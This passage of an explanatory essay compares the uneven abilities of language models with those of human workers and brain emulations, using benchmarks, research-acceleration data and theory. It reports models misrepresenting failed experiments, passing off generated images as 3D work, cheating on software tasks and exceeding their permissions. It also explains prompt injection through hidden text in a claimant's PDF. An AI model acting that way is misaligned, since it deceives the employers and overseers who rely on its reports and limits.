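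*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. For example, if memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero, were left out, the model would have 57 points out of 90, or 63 percent.

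### Is jaggedness only in the eye of the beholder?

All these measures use people as the standard, so one could object that jaggedness is a fact about human expectations. Morris and colleagues call the concept "inherently anthropocentric". If language models were the reference population, humans would look jagged. A person can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head, takes years to learn a language, and forgets most of what she reads.

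The objection is right that users stop finding a model's failures surprising once they have learned where it fails, even if its scores stay the same. It is also right that no profile is smooth in itself, since someone has to decide which tasks count as equally difficult.

People designed existing jobs for other people. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that humans are also jagged relative to one another, and that the worry about AI is that it may be jagged in an "alien way" that institutions are not built to handle. For example, an insurer's procedures allow for a tired claims handler who misreads a date, but not for one who has read every policy the company ever issued and doesn't remember this morning's call.

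The demands of a job also don't depend on what anyone expects of the worker. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which mental abilities their main activities required, without asking them to guess what AI could do. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and practised skills received the most weight in nearly every activity. The researchers then combined these weights with the models' profiles, using a formula that can be set either to let a strong ability make up for a weak one or to let the weakest necessary ability decide the result. If settling a claim requires remembering the morning's call, an agent that has no memory of it will fail, even if its manager understands why.

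## Where language models surpass and fall short of human workers

Language models are furthest ahead of individual people in mathematics. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. In the same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit for the solution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with a colleague at Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that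 work.

Part of this lead comes from the number of agents. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work. No living mathematician could work that long. Ten thousand copies of an emulated mathematician could put in the same hours, but they would all have one person's training, while each agent starts with some knowledge of every field that mathematicians have written about.

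Models are nearly as strong in theoretical physics when someone else has set the problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. All 50 calculations were well defined, so a physicist had already decided what was worth calculating.

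*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, an undated summary of expert interviews by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that most of the experts saw models' failure to produce original scientific insights as a major shortcoming. More recent results in mathematics show that models can do original work, at least where a computer can check the solution. The experts also named hard-to-check work, reliability, and learning on the job as weaknesses, and models still have trouble with all three.

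The leading models have different strengths, too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an Epoch index that combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. An employer can buy access to both models, and their combined abilities are slightly more even than those of either one alone.

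### Whole jobs

Few jobs consist of well-defined problems, so Epoch tested whether models could do the work of its own staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 realistic tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

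The researchers then graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average. A score of 100 percent would have meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

The models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to write their answers, and 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it produced a chart too crowded to read, while a human designer given the same task drew a clean one.

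An average of 65 percent is therefore less useful than it sounds. The requirements that models met may have been the easier ones, and failing the other third can make the rest of the work useless. Even a well-written report on the pilot experiment would still have misinformed its readers. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. Somebody also has to find the mistakes before anyone can fix them. Finding the one in the pilot experiment means asking why so many runs came back empty, which is much of the work the researcher would be paid to do.

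Epoch has removed basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered makes the average understate how much of all the work they can do. The effect here is small, since adding a twelfth task with full marks would raise an average of 65 percent only to about 68.

Newer models have not passed either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch's second round of tests, published on 17 November according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. None of the six models tested met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index. Eleven tasks at one research organisation can't represent office work in general, but they come with the background and standards of a real workplace, which most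 tests leave out.

Language models score higher on professional tasks that outsiders have turned into tests. Mercor, a company that builds such tests with experts, reports in *APEX Benchmarks* that the best agent scored 75.5 percent on several-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting, and 61.8 percent in accounting. Mercor's results are also a reason for caution about public tests. On one that requires finding obscure information online, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4 percent on the original questions and 63.2 percent on a version extended with Mercor's own questions. The new questions may be harder, but models may also have trained on material similar to the old ones.

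Freelance projects allow a much broader comparison, because they are complete pieces of work that people have sold. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 such projects, most of them from 358 experienced freelancers who sold the researchers samples of past work. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed, and the professional's finished product. The projects range from architecture and product design to animation, audio and data analysis. They took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, and the median cost was $200.

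Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a page from one of the two organisations that created the index, reports that three people judge each project by majority vote and agree about 94 percent of the time.

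When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6 percent of the failures and missing or unfinished parts, such as a video that stopped early, in 35.7 percent. In 14.8 percent the agent contradicted itself, for example by drawing a house differently from one view to the next. (Some projects failed in more than one way.)

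By July 2026 the best rate was about six times higher. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the other organisation behind the index, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 a rate of 16.1 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the rate would be 14.6 percent even if the model had failed the remaining 22. The index makers' page, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, now gives 15.8 percent, probably because it includes the missing projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best rate today is probably higher.

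Some of the rise came from giving the agents more resources. The early agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while the later ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The later agents also had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and over 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, because the first usually overrated its own work.

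The Center for AI Safety shows three Fable 5 projects in detail and considers none of them finished. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked good at first sight, but its prongs were crudely rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model and an attractive picture that was supposed to show it but came from an image generator.

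To catch that trick, a judge has to open the 3D file, and AI judges are bad at this. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about the older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 percent, compared with the 6.25 percent that human judges had found. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may help developers track progress, but a client who relied on it would accept a lot of bad work.

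A low automation rate does not mean that one person would do much better. The index compares each agent with a different specialist on each project, and Mazeika and colleagues describe remote work as an aggregate of many people's skills. An em of a good animator can't design a ring or mix a song. If the animator were excellent at three of the 23 project categories, and the categories were equally common, her em would complete about 13 percent of the projects, slightly fewer than Fable 5.

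An em would know which 13 percent of the index's projects she could complete. Her employer could cover nearly the whole index with one em for each specialty, while more copies of Fable 5 would mostly fail at the same projects. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to clients, such as customer service and tutoring, where an em's social skill should be most useful.

### Long projects and reliability

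Until 2026 many people expected length to be the main obstacle: a model could do an hour's work but would lose its way in a week's. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's estimated chance of success is

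$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ equals 0.8, which works out as $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50 percent success rate at an agent's horizon is an average across tasks, and its success rate on individual tasks of that length can vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures at that length therefore came from tasks it failed every time.

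The 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March, at about 12 hours. The best model's 80 percent horizon at around that time was only 1 hour and 10 minutes. Success therefore fell from 80 to 50 percent when tasks were about ten times longer, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.6.

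Models can now finish much longer tasks than they could then. METR published its latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figure is usually the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time. If that is true here, and the length for 80 percent success is still about a tenth of that, an employer who wants four successes in five should limit models to tasks that take a person about half a day.

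These lengths are rough. Cotra's figure of 12 hours had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The rate of improvement is therefore better established than the horizons themselves.

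In other kinds of work, length seems to matter much less. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* describes a study in which Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. Workers who knew the jobs rated AI models' output on these tasks more than 60,000 times. Depending on the model, about 50 to 75 percent of the results were at least minimally sufficient without editing. When tasks were ten times longer, success fell by only six or seven percentage points. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken a professional, and the models did about as well on the long ones as on the short ones, or slightly better.

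| Work tested | Standard for success | Effect of a task ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Software, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR) | Mostly automatic checks | About 30 points lower |
| Text tasks from many occupations (MIT) | Minimally sufficient to a worker in the field | 6 to 7 points lower |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | As good as a professional's finished work | No fall |

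The three results seem to contradict one another because they measure different things. METR's tasks are all of a similar kind, so longer ones mostly have more steps that depend on one another. METR excludes long jobs that are easy to split up. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is to repair a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Freelance work often takes a long time because people draw slowly. An illustration might take an artist all day and a model a few minutes. Transcribing a piece of music can be quick for a musician, but current models can't do it.

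Mixing such different work can completely hide the effect of project length. Suppose there are 100 short projects, 20 in coding and 80 in music, and 100 long ones, 80 in coding and 20 in music. An agent completes 90 percent of the short coding projects and 50 percent of the long ones. In music, it completes 10 percent of the short projects and none of the long ones. It does worse on long projects in both fields, yet it completes 40 long projects overall and only 26 short ones, because more of the long ones are in coding.

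The results also depend on how the models were tested. Mertens and colleagues gave them all the information they needed, accepted work that was barely good enough, and used tasks that were short pieces of a job rather than whole projects. In an office, finding the information is often the slow part, and a longer task gives an agent more chances to miss something.

Task length may also help explain the small effect in the MIT study. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Longer tasks were harder for the models, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where length made little difference. If many of the MIT study's text tasks were in that range, one would expect only a small decline. This can't explain the Remote Labor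 Index results, since half of its projects took more than 11.5 hours.

The Remote Labor Index also can't reliably detect small effects of project length. With four groups of 60 projects each, Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent would come to nine or ten successes per group, and chance alone could easily move a group's rate by five percentage points either way. A decline as gentle as the one in the MIT study would be hard to see. The index is good evidence that being short doesn't make a project safe to give to an agent, but weaker evidence that length makes no difference.

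For an employer, the kind of work is a better guide than its length to whether a language model can do it. The models' clearest weakness is judgement, and one that can complete a week-long programming task may still be unable to choose which tasks are worth doing. METR's November tests included open-ended tasks as well as checkable ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

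Models also have trouble learning from experience. In July 2026, Benjamin Ou and Greg Burnham had leading models play the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times. The models did not improve with practice and scored far below expert humans, according to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. An em that can form memories should get better at the game, as the person it emulates would. A model can still become very good at a game through training. On the strategy video game Slay the Spire, the best models struggled to win at all, but six months later they won over 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart. At the hardest level, the best of them won 20 percent of runs, compared with about 85 percent for top human players.

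Reliability also depends on whether an agent does what its employer asked. The Center for AI Safety reported that METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI later tested what its models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but on a single test by the model's own developer. The test measured whether models stayed within their permissions, so it doesn't show whether the newer model would also stop faking pictures of bathrooms.

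People also cheat. A claims handler, or an emulation of her, may copy last year's assessment to save time, but her manager knows to look for that.

### Physical work

Surprisingly, the models in the MIT study did better on text tasks from installation, maintenance and repair, with a success rate above 70 percent, than on text tasks from law, where the rate was below 50 percent. Text is a small part of a repairer's job, though. A model can write the instructions for replacing a boiler valve, but a person still has to replace it.

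Roboticists have known about this gap for decades. Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is called *Moravec's paradox*. His explanation was that animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so the human brain has large, highly refined parts that do these things without effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it seems hard to people partly because they are not very good at it.

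Robots have improved quickly, and general-purpose language models can now control them to some extent. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested models on ten tasks in a simulated humanoid body. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be between about 50 and 70 percent.

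That is impressive for a system built mainly to work with text. But a simulation contains only the physics that its programmers put in. Real joints wear out, cameras get dirty, and cardboard boxes give way when squeezed. A fall in a simulation does no harm, whereas a real robot could drop a boiler on someone's foot, and an average success rate doesn't reflect how serious that failure is. Ten tasks is also far fewer than a caretaker does in a morning.

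Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the robot handled real objects in a working factory. But factories are among the most orderly places where people do physical work, and picking and packing is one narrow job within them. The success rate also doesn't measure how fast the robot works or how much supervision it needs. If each attempt is one part, a line that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would have 40 failures, and someone would have to notice and fix them.

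Comparing the two figures can't establish which approach is better, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a general model attempting ten simulated tasks, while Google's robot ran models the company had developed for robots. Neither test shows a single system that can do the legal research, pack the car parts and find out why the corridor lights have failed.

An em would have a person's physical skills as well as their professional knowledge, because the same brain holds both. An insurer's em sent to inspect a flooded warehouse would know without instructions to test a wet floor before stepping on it and to lift a soaked carton from underneath. It would only need some practice with its new body.

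An em would still need a good enough robot body. People use touch all the time to judge how firmly to hold something, and an em with numb metal fingers would drop things much as a person with very cold hands does. Physical work would mainly be a hardware problem for an em, which would need hands that can feel, joints that respond quickly enough, and batteries that last a shift. A language model needs the same hardware, and it also needs the physical skill that people start learning as infants.

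## Why the profile is uneven and whether it will stay so

Language models learn first from human text but don't end up with roughly human abilities, partly because training copies what people wrote, but not how they came to write it.

Suppose an insurer trains a network on a thousand past decisions by one claims handler. She rejected some claims because the photographs showed rust that was older than the storm, and those claims happened to come with unusually long letters. A network that looks for rust and a network that counts words would both reproduce her decisions, so training would reward them equally. Their decisions would first differ when a short letter arrived with a photograph showing old rust. A faithful emulation of the claims handler would look for the rust, because it would have the parts of her brain that do so.

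The two kinds of copy therefore have different weaknesses. If an emulation has a faulty rule for strengthening connections between neurons, everything that depends on learning will suffer. A language model tends to be weak where the writing it was trained on is scarce or misleading. People rarely write down what everyone can do, so there are many books on insurance law and hardly any on remembering what a colleague said this morning. Finished work also leaves out most of the effort behind it, such as the approaches a mathematician tried before the one in the published proof.

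### More data and worse extrapolation

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) proposes in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* that language models are uneven because they have learned from more data than people have but are worse at extrapolating from it. They should therefore do better than people on common problems and worse on rare ones.

Cunningham's mathematical model treats a question as a list $q$ of $p$ features, each equal to 1 or −1. The right answer is a weighted sum of the features. Nobody knows the weights in advance, and each has a variance of $\sigma^2$. Someone who has seen earlier questions with their answers can work out something about the weights, and the expected squared error on a new question is then

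$$\sigma^2 \lVert (I - P_Q)\,q \rVert^2.$$

Here $P_Q\,q$ is the part of the new question that the learner can build by adding and subtracting multiples of old questions, and only the remainder causes errors.

For example, let the features of a claim be the building's age, the shape of its roof and the cause of the damage. A learner has seen a storm claim on an old building with a flat roof, (1, 1, 1), and a fire claim on a similar building, (1, 1, −1). It can value a storm claim on a new building with a pitched roof, (−1, −1, 1), without error, because the features are the opposite of those in the second claim. But a storm claim on a new building with a flat roof, (−1, 1, 1), has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, because the learner has never seen age and roof shape vary separately and can't tell which of them matters. If it had seen no claims, the error would be $3\sigma^2$.

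Averaged over all possible questions, the error is $\sigma^2(p - r)$, where $r$ is the number of independent questions the learner has seen. A millionth file about an old building with a flat roof doesn't increase $r$, so it doesn't reduce the error. A model can therefore have read far more than any person and still lack the few unusual cases that a claims handler saw in fifteen years.

This covers only half of Cunningham's explanation. In the equations, the person and the chatbot extrapolate the same way and differ only in what they have seen. The other half, that models extrapolate worse, is an extra assumption. It is more interesting because more data alone might not fix the problem. Cunningham also lists, as a possible implication of the theory, that human abilities set an upper limit on what language models can do. The mathematical results of 2026 rule that out, unless the data includes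 the millions of solutions that models try and a checker grades during reinforcement learning.

Hanson attributes the difference to how brains and programs are built. He argues that a brain's abilities are integrated, while engineers divide ordinary software into modules so that they can change one without breaking the others. When the claims handler talks to an angry broker, her memory of his last claim affects her tone, and his answer affects what she looks up next. In a program with separate modules for records, speech and arithmetic, the modules can share only the information their designers thought to include.

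Hanson was thinking of programs that people write by hand. A language model is not much like one, since a single network handles the law, the tone and the arithmetic. But engineers add modules when they turn the model into an agent, such as a file of notes for memory and a separate program for drawing. GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign is the sort of failure Hanson's argument predicts. The picture didn't match the 3D model because GPT-5.5 and the image generator had no shared plan of the room.

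### Toner's causes, and which of them would hinder an em

In the October 2025 talk, Toner suggested four reasons why AI might stay jagged. The first is that some work is much easier to check than other work, and reinforcement learning works best where checking is easy. Toner's example of hard-to-check work is choosing summer camps for several children. The dates have to fit, the children want to be with their friends, and the reviews vary in quality. Most parents manage it, but it is hard to say how a computer should score the result.

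An em would start with whatever judgement its original had acquired, but it would need such a score to get much better. People also get poor feedback on business strategy, because the results take years to arrive and depend on many other things, and an em would learn from the same feedback. Employers who trained a hundred copies and kept the best would also need some way to tell which was best.

The second cause is that some context is hard to give a model. A programmer can paste in a whole code base, but one of Toner's colleagues, who manages grants at Georgetown University, has to use several awkward web portals and partly outdated guidance documents. She also has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether that person prefers email or a phone call. An em of this colleague would know all of this on its first day. An em from outside the university could learn it as any new employee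 does, though that might take months.

For language models, this obstacle seems to be shrinking in at least one workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, describes teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions, because agents had become good at solving these problems. Questions to one of the main internal support channels also fell. But an agent can read the error messages and code that broken research software leaves, and it has no similar record to read for the person at Georgetown who grants exceptions.

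The third cause is hostile settings. Nobody is trying to mislead the model a scientist uses to analyse data, but an insurance claimant could hide a line of white text in a PDF telling any AI that reads the file to approve the claim. This is a *prompt injection*, and it can work because an agent receives both its employer's instructions and the claimant's documents as text. Military users face opponents with far more money and patience. Toner granted that models were becoming harder to trick, but expected large differences between industries to remain.

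An em would ignore the white text, as a person would, but it could be easier to defraud than the person it was copied from. A swindler normally gets one or two attempts before a claims handler becomes suspicious. Someone who stole a copy of her em could try ten thousand lies on it, restarting it after each one so that it never became suspicious, and then use the best lie on every other copy. Attackers can already do something similar with a language model by buying access to it.

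The last cause Toner gives is physical work, which her examples show can matter even in jobs that look purely mental. An event planner can do most of the job from a laptop but does it better after walking through the venue. Robots can already handle some materials science research, where a machine mixes powders and measures the results. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts that don't quite work and then finds out why, and his apparatus once had a takeaway container taped to it. When he worked in Germany, an experienced colleague could in theory have advised him by video call. That would count as remote work, but the advice would draw on 40 or 50 years of handling equipment.

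An em of that German scientist could give the advice even without a body, but a language model can learn only what people have recorded about such work.

### Are the gaps closing?

The lowest scores have risen from one generation of models to the next. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, and GPT-5 scored zero on only one. The spread between abilities still grew slightly, because the best scores rose too. A model can therefore lose its weaknesses and remain uneven. If it eventually did everything at least as well as a good professional and some things a thousand times better, no employer would need a person to make up for its unevenness.

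The pattern also holds for some work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that the best models were "clearly below the bar" on METR's evaluation-design task a year ago, while newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the METR staff's verdict that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a design can be competent even if nobody would want to run it. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish, so people may have trouble telling when this gap has closed.

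Progress of this kind may be mostly limited to work that developers can check. They train models intensively on such work and hope that the ability carries over to work they can't check. If it carries over well, judgement will improve as programming has, but later. If it doesn't, each new generation will extend the lead in mathematics and improve less and more slowly elsewhere. The improvement in evaluation design is some evidence of carry-over, but it is only one kind of task, and the improvement was only one grade.

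### Whether automated research would repair the rest

Many people in the field are not much troubled by the remaining weaknesses, because they expect AI to fix them. Toner called this a typical view among people who think jaggedness is temporary. It goes roughly as follows:

1. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, which models do well.
2. Models will therefore speed up AI research, and better models will speed it up more.
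3. Faster research will find ways to remove whatever weaknesses are left, including those that still slow research down.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of this happening before 2029.

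OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November 2026, has the most detailed figures on the first step, and they are very uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises them.

| Research work that OpenAI gave to agents | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
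| Tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25%, August to October |

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise from 23 to 46 percent doesn't show how much the models themselves improved. Researchers who trust their agents more may hand over harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement, or they may have learned to avoid the tasks that agents get wrong, which would exaggerate it. The task lengths are also estimates. And in the September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge which tasks succeeded, a method that greatly overrated GPT-5.5's work when the Center for AI Safety tried it on freelance projects.

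Even if the figure is taken at face value, an agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time saves less than half of the work. Suppose that a task takes a researcher three hours, and that checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour and always reveals whether it failed. If the researcher has to redo every failed task from scratch, the average time per task is $0.5 + 0.54 \times 3 = 2.12$ hours, so the work goes about 1.4 times as fast. It would go 2.7 times as fast at a 79 percent success rate, but only 1.09 times as fast at 25 percent.

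Researchers seem to value their agents more than that. In the November report's survey, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. The question was hypothetical, though, and people sometimes misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2026 note on researcher productivity, Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, recalls an early 2025 METR experiment in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

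An experiment avoids that problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of their own active time for the same task, which was to reduce the running time of a script that further trains a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

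That is a large difference between two models from the same year. It doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it, since both groups had AI. If Opus 4.6 already helped, the total gain from AI would be larger. The task also suited the models, because a script's running time is easy to measure. A company that uses agents this way still has to decide which scripts are worth speeding up.

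METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on tasks they choose once they have it, and the increase in the value of their work. These can differ a lot. For example, a researcher might use an agent to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes that would have taken two days by hand, but without AI the researcher would never have made it. The pilot avoids this complication by fixing the task, but that also means it can't measure how much more research gets done.

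The best evidence for the second step as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On a logarithmic scale, AI's share of the speedup is a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. That figure is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of rapid automation.

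The doubling is uncertain. The factor could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A bigger problem for the argument about jaggedness is that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may apply only to what Anthropic's models already do well.

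Toner's first cause makes the third step doubtful. An automated researcher improves a model by trying a change and measuring whether it helped. It can run thousands of such trials overnight for programming, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Judgement is weak because good choices are hard to score, and it is hard to improve for the same reason. Other weaknesses are hard to fix for different reasons. Swindlers improve their methods whenever insurers improve their defences, and better AI is available to both. A faster researcher would still have to wait for a robot arm to wear out, and somebody would still have to ask who grants exceptions at Georgetown.

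The human brain gives people who expect the gaps to close a good argument. A claims handler learned judgement, office politics and how to carry a wet carton in a few decades, without anyone scoring each attempt, using a brain that runs on about twenty watts. A way of learning all these skills therefore exists, and it can run on something as small as a brain. Several of the models' weaknesses may also come from one missing ability, learning lastingly from a small amount of experience. Researchers would then need to find one good method rather than repair judgement, context and physical skill separately. A machine can test some forms of this learning, for instance by measuring how quickly a model improves at an unfamiliar game.

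Nobody knows whether these weaknesses have a common cause. If they do, the profile could change quickly after years of little change, and past trends would give little warning. If they don't, researchers will probably fix them in order, starting with the easiest to measure. Toner's position is compatible with either possibility, since she accepts that AI may surpass people at nearly everything in the long run. She argues that the order and timing matter because people have to live through the years in between.

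### How much a slow part holds back the whole

Even if automated research can repair every weakness eventually, the unrepaired ones will slow it down in the meantime. Suppose that models make 75 percent of research work ten times faster, and that the other 25 percent, such as deciding what to investigate, takes as long as ever. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 7.5 days for the fast part and 25 for the slow part, 32.5 in all. The speed-up is

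$$\frac{1}{0.75/10 + 0.25} \approx 3.1.$$

Infinitely fast models would eliminate the 7.5 days, but 25 days would remain, so research could never go more than four times as fast.

The slow part now takes up 77 percent of the time. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main obstacles. In September, people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote.

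Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's central conclusions that nothing it observed at Anthropic would prevent further acceleration. This need not contradict OpenAI, because a bottleneck is hard to detect while the overall speed-up is far below the limit it sets. If 25 percent of the work stays at its original speed, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires the rest to go only 2.2 times faster. Doubling the speed of that part again would still raise the total to 2.4. A company in this position would see steady acceleration and no obvious obstacle, even though its overall speed-up could never exceed four.

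The slow share need not stay at 25 percent. These are the speed-ups for smaller shares:

| Slow share of the work | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | none |

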